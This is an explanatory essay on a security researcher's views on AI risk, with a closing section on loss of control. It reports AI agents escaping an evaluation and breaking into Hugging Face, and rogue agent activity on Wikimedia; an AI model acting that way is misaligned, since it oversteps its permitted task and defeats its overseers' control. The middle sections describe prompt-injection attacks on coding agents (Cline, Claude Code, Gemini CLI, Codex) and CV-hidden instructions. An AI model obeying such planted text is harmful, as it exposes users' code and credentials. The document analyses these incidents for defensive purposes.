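CodeRabbit says it already used sandboxes, but one conventional program was running outside them by mistake. One could therefore object that the flaw was not specific to AI, since a code-checking service without AI could have made the same error, and Amiet's attack would have worked the same way.

Hamiel largely accepts this. "Most of AI security is just application and product security," he told The AI Summit, because a model does nothing until someone builds it into an application. He said that almost none of the attacks in the talk used prompt injection, and the talk's title includes the words "old school." Amiet also writes that developers need to understand the systems around the model as well as prompt injection. The objection therefore applies mainly to people who cite CodeRabbit as evidence that LLMs are easy to manipulate. SC Media made roughly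 this mistake when it linked the theft of CodeRabbit's secrets to malicious prompts. The attack Amiet describes used a configuration file and no malicious prompt.

But Hamiel also claims that AI is making these old flaws more common and more harmful. The evidence that it makes them more harmful is fairly good. Tens of thousands of customers gave CodeRabbit access to their code because they wanted AI reviews, and one mistake at the company put them all at risk. An older tool with the same permissions would have been equally dangerous, but AI gave people a new reason to grant them.

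The evidence that the flaws are more common is weaker. Kudelski's researchers chose which products to attack and didn't compare those products with similar ones that have no AI. New companies that grow quickly often neglect security, whatever they sell. Amiet blamed many of the problems on developers' general lack of security knowledge. Randall Degges of the security firm Snyk told Fortune (2025) that supply chain weaknesses had always been a problem but were "even more prevalent now with AI tools". But Degges was giving an opinion, not a count, and Snyk sells protection against such weaknesses.

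The early GitLab flaw in Qodo Merge is a better example of what AI changed. A stranger could not talk ordinary software into writing "/approve". Qodo fixed the flaw conventionally, by stopping the tool's answers from beginning with a slash. This fits Hamiel's view that AI security is mostly application security, but application developers now also have to treat their own LLM's output as cautiously as a message from a stranger.

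### Coding agents in 2026

A real attack combined both kinds of weakness the next year. According to Krebs on Security (2026), on 28 January someone filed an issue, or problem report, with the developers of Cline, a coding agent. The issue's title looked like a performance report but contained an instruction to install a particular package. The attacker then exploited several more vulnerabilities to get the package into an official Cline update. As a result, Cline users received a second AI agent that they had not agreed to install.

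That August, researchers from the company Novee said at the Black Hat conference that they had found critical flaws in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. According to *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026), they attacked the agents in each company's own GitHub repositories, where the agents ran with default settings. A single issue written by a stranger could start an attack.

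A prompt injection in an issue led Anthropic's Claude Code to run the attacker's code, which could read files and steal credentials for GitHub and Anthropic. Anthropic released several patches. The researchers also got around limits on which commands Google's Gemini CLI could run. They could steal credentials and potentially tamper with software that other people would download. Google rated the flaw 10 out of 10 for severity and changed which material the agent trusts when it runs without a person present. OpenAI's Codex read standing instructions from a file that an attacker could alter during one stage of an automated job, so the planted text also affected later stages. OpenAI separated the stages in its own repository and warned other developers not to trust the file.

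Novee traced the flaws to the harness, the software that gives an agent its tools, permissions and memory. This finding supports Hamiel's view that the application around a model deserves most of the attention. It also suggests that his 2025 examples understated how much prompt injection can contribute. The attack at Anthropic started with an injection and became serious because of the agent's access.

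Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all made changes, a better response than in 2025, when some vendors hadn't even replied to Kudelski. The comparison isn't fair, though, because these three companies are far larger than most makers of coding tools and have more people to handle such reports. The designs had improved less. Three of the leading AI companies were still, by default, letting agents with valuable credentials read text from strangers.

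Smaller products had similar problems. Endor Labs, another security firm, audited seven platforms for building AI workflows and reported fourteen findings. Some were accidental, but in at least one case the developers had deliberately included the ability to run commands. Endor Labs argues that this is acceptable in a tool on a developer's own computer, where the user can already run anything, but not in a service that strangers can reach over a network.

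The fixes from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI don't protect everyone who copied the old designs. Novee warned that organisations with similar automated workflows might still be vulnerable. Those organisations will have to check for themselves what their agents can read and which credentials those agents hold.

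## Which claims about AI does he think are inflated, and which risks does he put first?

Hamiel blames hype for much of the carelessness his team found. In July 2025 he told The AI Summit that excitement about generative AI had driven many vendors to add it to their products without dealing with the risks. Their customers take on those risks, often without knowing it. An attacker might use the new features to read private data or influence a business decision. "We're willing to trade away a lot of security," he said, though nobody was yet sure what the benefits were.

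In an interview for Facets.cloud's *AI x DevOps* podcast, published on 15 July 2025, he said he did not expect LLMs to become artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do whatever people can do. He also rejected the idea that AI was improving exponentially. He thought the goal of a superintelligence that leaves nobody on earth with a job was silly and "almost beside the point" for people with work to do.

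### Who gains, and why first impressions mislead

Hamiel told listeners to remember that the heads of AI companies benefit when people believe their predictions. He called what they say "marketing material". He was just as critical of influencers. He said developers were swapping one set of problems for another rather than becoming a hundred times more productive. They spent less time writing code and more time debugging it and fitting it into larger applications. He accepted that some developers would reasonably prefer that.

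Security firms have a motive to exaggerate danger, but that doesn't make their claims false, so Hamiel favours testing a tool where it will be used. He has spent most of his career at firms that serve many customers, which lets him compare claims with those customers' experience. He has seen AI experiments succeed at one organisation and fail at another, often because the second had not organised its data. He told colleagues at his own company who wanted to do everything with AI that the AI was the easy part.

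He also distrusts first impressions. When a new model comes out, he said, people are amazed, and two or three days later they start posting the things it can't do, such as finish a game of chess. He described the same pattern in his own work, where he would ask an LLM for a short description, think the result was good, then read it again and find that it had left out his main points. In the time it took to make several more attempts, he could have written the paragraph himself. He never uses generative AI for his blog, because he writes to find out what he thinks.

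A study published that month supports his distinction between feeling productive and being productive. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had finished 20% faster, according to AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). The result is a good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed, but coding agents have improved a great deal since, so it is a poor guide to how much time today's tools save.

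### What he thought AI could do, and what it did next

Hamiel's team tries AI tools for nearly everything, and he considers them useful for coding and gathering information. In security, he saw the most benefit where an LLM helped a conventional tool. His example was Fuzzomatic, which Kudelski Security credits to Amiet. It fuzzes software written in Rust, meaning that it feeds a program large amounts of unexpected input to see whether it breaks. Many developers skip fuzzing because someone first has to write code that delivers the input to the right parts of the program. Fuzzomatic has an LLM read the project's structure and documentation and write that code, then runs the tests automatically. Hamiel said it got great results. This is a sensible job for an unreliable system because a bad test does little harm.

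He was more cautious about AI that finds and repairs flaws by itself. He said SQL injection is fairly easy to spot, but flaws in an application's business logic are much harder, as are flaws that appear only when input passes through several parts of a large program. He thought AI would need time to handle those harder flaws, and that the evidence so far consisted of anecdotes and small trials.

He also thought progress was levelling off. In his view, new models brought some improvements, but more data and computer chips would not lead to superintelligence. "I don't think you can scale your way out of this problem," he said. He thought LLMs needed a new innovation, and that the next couple of years would show whether one arrived. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), published four days earlier, also cited evidence that improvement had recently slowed.

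The prediction has held up poorly. Willison now places a tipping point for coding agents in November 2025, four months after the interview, and links it to the models Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1. In January 2026, the security writer Bruce Schneier wrote that AI systems were getting better at finding and exploiting flaws (Schneier 2026, *January 2026 Archives*).

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated network in every run they completed.

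A simulation can't show how the models would fare against a real company's defenders, but this result goes well beyond the anecdotes and small trials Hamiel described. He was wrong about a plateau, at least in coding and hacking. It's harder to say whether he was also wrong about scale, because AI companies keep many of their training methods private and outsiders can't easily separate the effect of new ideas from that of more computing power.

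His security advice applies to capable models too, because giving an agent more access than it needs is more dangerous when the agent can find its own way through a network.

### Where a mistake matters most

Hamiel judges AI risk by how the system is used. A chatbot that answers common questions on a website is low risk, he said on the podcast, but one that gave medical advice and prescribed drugs would need very different precautions. He tells companies to begin by asking, "Is this high risk or safety critical?" He wouldn't want ChatGPT to run air traffic control, or a doctor to accept a strange answer just because it came from ChatGPT. He allowed that this might change.

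His reason is that AI makes different mistakes from people. People get tired or take on work beyond their skills, and they make more errors as a task gets harder. Employers can plan for this by shortening a twelve-hour shift or having a second person check the difficult cases. But generative AI can fail at any level of difficulty for no obvious reason, so checking only the difficult cases isn't enough. Hamiel's example was a system that denied George Washington was the first US president.

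Earlier in the same interview he said that AI's performance drops sharply as problems become more complex, which seems to contradict this. Both statements can be true if AI fails more often on hard tasks but still fails unexpectedly on easy ones. In that case its mistakes are partly predictable, and extra checks on the hard tasks are still worthwhile.

Putting an expert in charge may not solve the problem. Researchers writing in AI Frontiers, who had studied people working with AI in safety-critical settings since 2020, found that AI tools can make people perform much worse and that bad predictions tend to mislead even experts. A doctor who would have made the right diagnosis alone may abandon it after seeing a wrong one from an AI. This supports Hamiel's reluctance to use AI in such work, but it also casts some doubt on his advice to have people review an AI's riskier decisions.

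In 2024 Hamiel wrote that companies were pushing generative AI into uses it was not ready for, and he placed those uses "in the red" on a diagram. When asked on the podcast a year later whether things had improved, he said they were "way worse" and pointed to the flaws his team was about to present at Black Hat. Those flaws show that the problem was serious, but they come from one round of attacks and so can't show whether it was getting worse.

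He discussed the subject on a panel at Black Hat's AI Summit that August. SiliconANGLE's *Bad code, malicious models and rogue agents* (2025) quotes another speaker, Apostol Vassilev of NIST, who put the success rate of attacks on AI agents at 100% and advised companies to expose agents only to systems and data they could do without. Hamiel similarly advises limiting an LLM's execution scope.

### SPAR

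SPAR is Hamiel's test of whether an AI product is safe to use. The letters stand for security, privacy, alignment and reliability, and he told The AI Summit that a product lacking any one of them is unsafe.

An employer might use a vendor's assistant to answer employees' questions about pay, leave and benefits, and connect it to the staff handbook, personnel files and job applications. This example builds on one from the podcast, in which a company sets up a chatbot that draws on its own documents.

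To be secure, an AI assistant has to withstand people who want to misuse it. A job applicant could hide an instruction in a CV, and the assistant might follow it when a manager asks for a summary of the candidates.

Privacy can fail without an attacker. Hamiel pointed out that a chatbot has no built-in permissions, so if a company gives it the finance department's files, any employee could ask what a colleague earns and get an answer. The vendor may also keep records of conversations to improve the product, or train its models on them. A contract can forbid this, but Hamiel noted that customers have no way to check whether the vendor complies.

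Hamiel calls a product aligned if it serves the user's best interests. Suppose the vendor has designed the assistant to save the employer money. When a new parent asks about leave, the assistant describes the shortest option and leaves out the others. Everything it says is true, but it isn't aligned in Hamiel's sense. AI safety researchers usually call a system aligned if it pursues the goals its makers intend. This assistant meets their definition because it does what the vendor wanted.

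The last condition is reliability. If the assistant tells someone with twenty days of holiday that they have thirty, they may book a trip they can't take.

SPAR is useful because a product can do well on three conditions and still hurt people through the fourth. But it doesn't set a threshold for passing, so a buyer still has to decide how much risk is acceptable for a particular use. If "secure" is taken literally, no assistant that reads strangers' text qualifies, since developers can't fully prevent prompt injection. SPAR also doesn't settle whose interests count when the customer and the user are different people, as the employer and the new parent are here.

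### Slower harms

Some of the risks that concern Hamiel build up gradually. He said on the podcast that he had warned for years about "cognitive atrophy", the loss of skills that people stop practising. He expected generative AI to make it worse because people can use it for so many different tasks. He compared AI to social networks, which seemed harmless when people used them to share photos of their dinner. He said that people might have made different choices if they had known what would follow, and that AI tools don't carry a warning label either.

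Later research gives this worry some support. Fast Company described a four-month experiment in which writers who used LLMs did worse on measures of brain activity, language and behaviour. Other studies, including some of medical and office workers, found that people who relied on AI for a task became less able to do it alone. Researchers warned in a newer study that if such effects accumulate, AI could erode the abilities it is supposed to support. It is still unknown whether they accumulate over years of daily use.

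Hamiel also worries about false information that persists after the conversation in which an AI produced it. He told Facets.cloud about a post in which he had argued that people may later accept as fact what an AI invents today. In his example, a clerk at a vehicle registration office tells you that you don't own your car. You reply that it's parked outside, but the clerk believes the computer. He said he didn't know whether training on AI-written text makes later models worse, and he knew of research supporting both answers.

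Hamiel rated slopsquatting as a fairly low risk when the podcast's host asked about it. In this attack, someone notices that a coding tool invents the name of a software package, then publishes a malicious package under that name. Hamiel thought a lot would have to go right for the attacker, because different models invent different names and a developer would have to use the invented package in a real project. He was more concerned about coding tools that add several packages to do the same job.

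### Extinction and loss of control

Hamiel did not mention human extinction or humanity losing control of AI in either of his July 2025 interviews. He called the question of whether a tool is on the path to superintelligence "kind of a distraction", but he was talking about people choosing tools for their daily work.

Brookings accepts that highly capable AI could pose extreme risks, but argues that present harms are more urgent and should come first, especially when researchers have limited resources.

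People who take existential risk seriously can reply that companies can patch a coding tool after an attack, as CodeRabbit did, but there may be no way to recover from losing control of AI. Methods for preventing that would have to be developed beforehand, which takes time. The rapid progress of 2026 strengthens this argument because it shows how quickly a reassuring estimate of AI's abilities can become outdated.

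The two kinds of work also overlap. An essay in TIME recommends independent audits of AI companies. Such audits have already exposed bias in facial recognition, and they could catch systems that evade human control or copy themselves. The essay also calls for human oversight of critical decisions, which Hamiel wants for ordinary security reasons. The harms may be connected too. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a sudden catastrophe with smaller, linked disruptions that build up until society can't recover. On that view, widespread loss of skills and unreliable records could be part of an existential risk, although neither is evidence that such a collapse has begun.

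Resources are still limited, and some work helps with only one kind of risk. For example, fixing the permissions on a company chatbot does little to prevent a catastrophe.

An incident in 2026 involved both concerns. In August METR described how OpenAI agents had escaped an evaluation and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In October Willison noted that "rogue" activity by OpenAI agents had also appeared on Wikimedia projects.

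In 2023 Hamiel warned about autonomous systems "spinning out of control" because he thought LLMs were too unreliable. The warning now looks prescient, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were dangerous because they were capable enough to break into the company's systems.

In this incident the agents themselves were the attackers, whereas his security work usually concerns outsiders who trick an LLM into misusing its access. Limiting access is still the obvious defence, but the limits have to hold against the agent as well as outsiders. Judging risk by intended use would not have been enough either, because the agents' assigned task was a test and the harm happened outside it.

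The incident gives people worried about loss of control evidence that agents can act in ways their developers neither intended nor prevented. It falls far short of showing that humanity could permanently lose control. Hamiel made his remarks in July 2025, about a year before the incident, so they don't show what he thinks of it.
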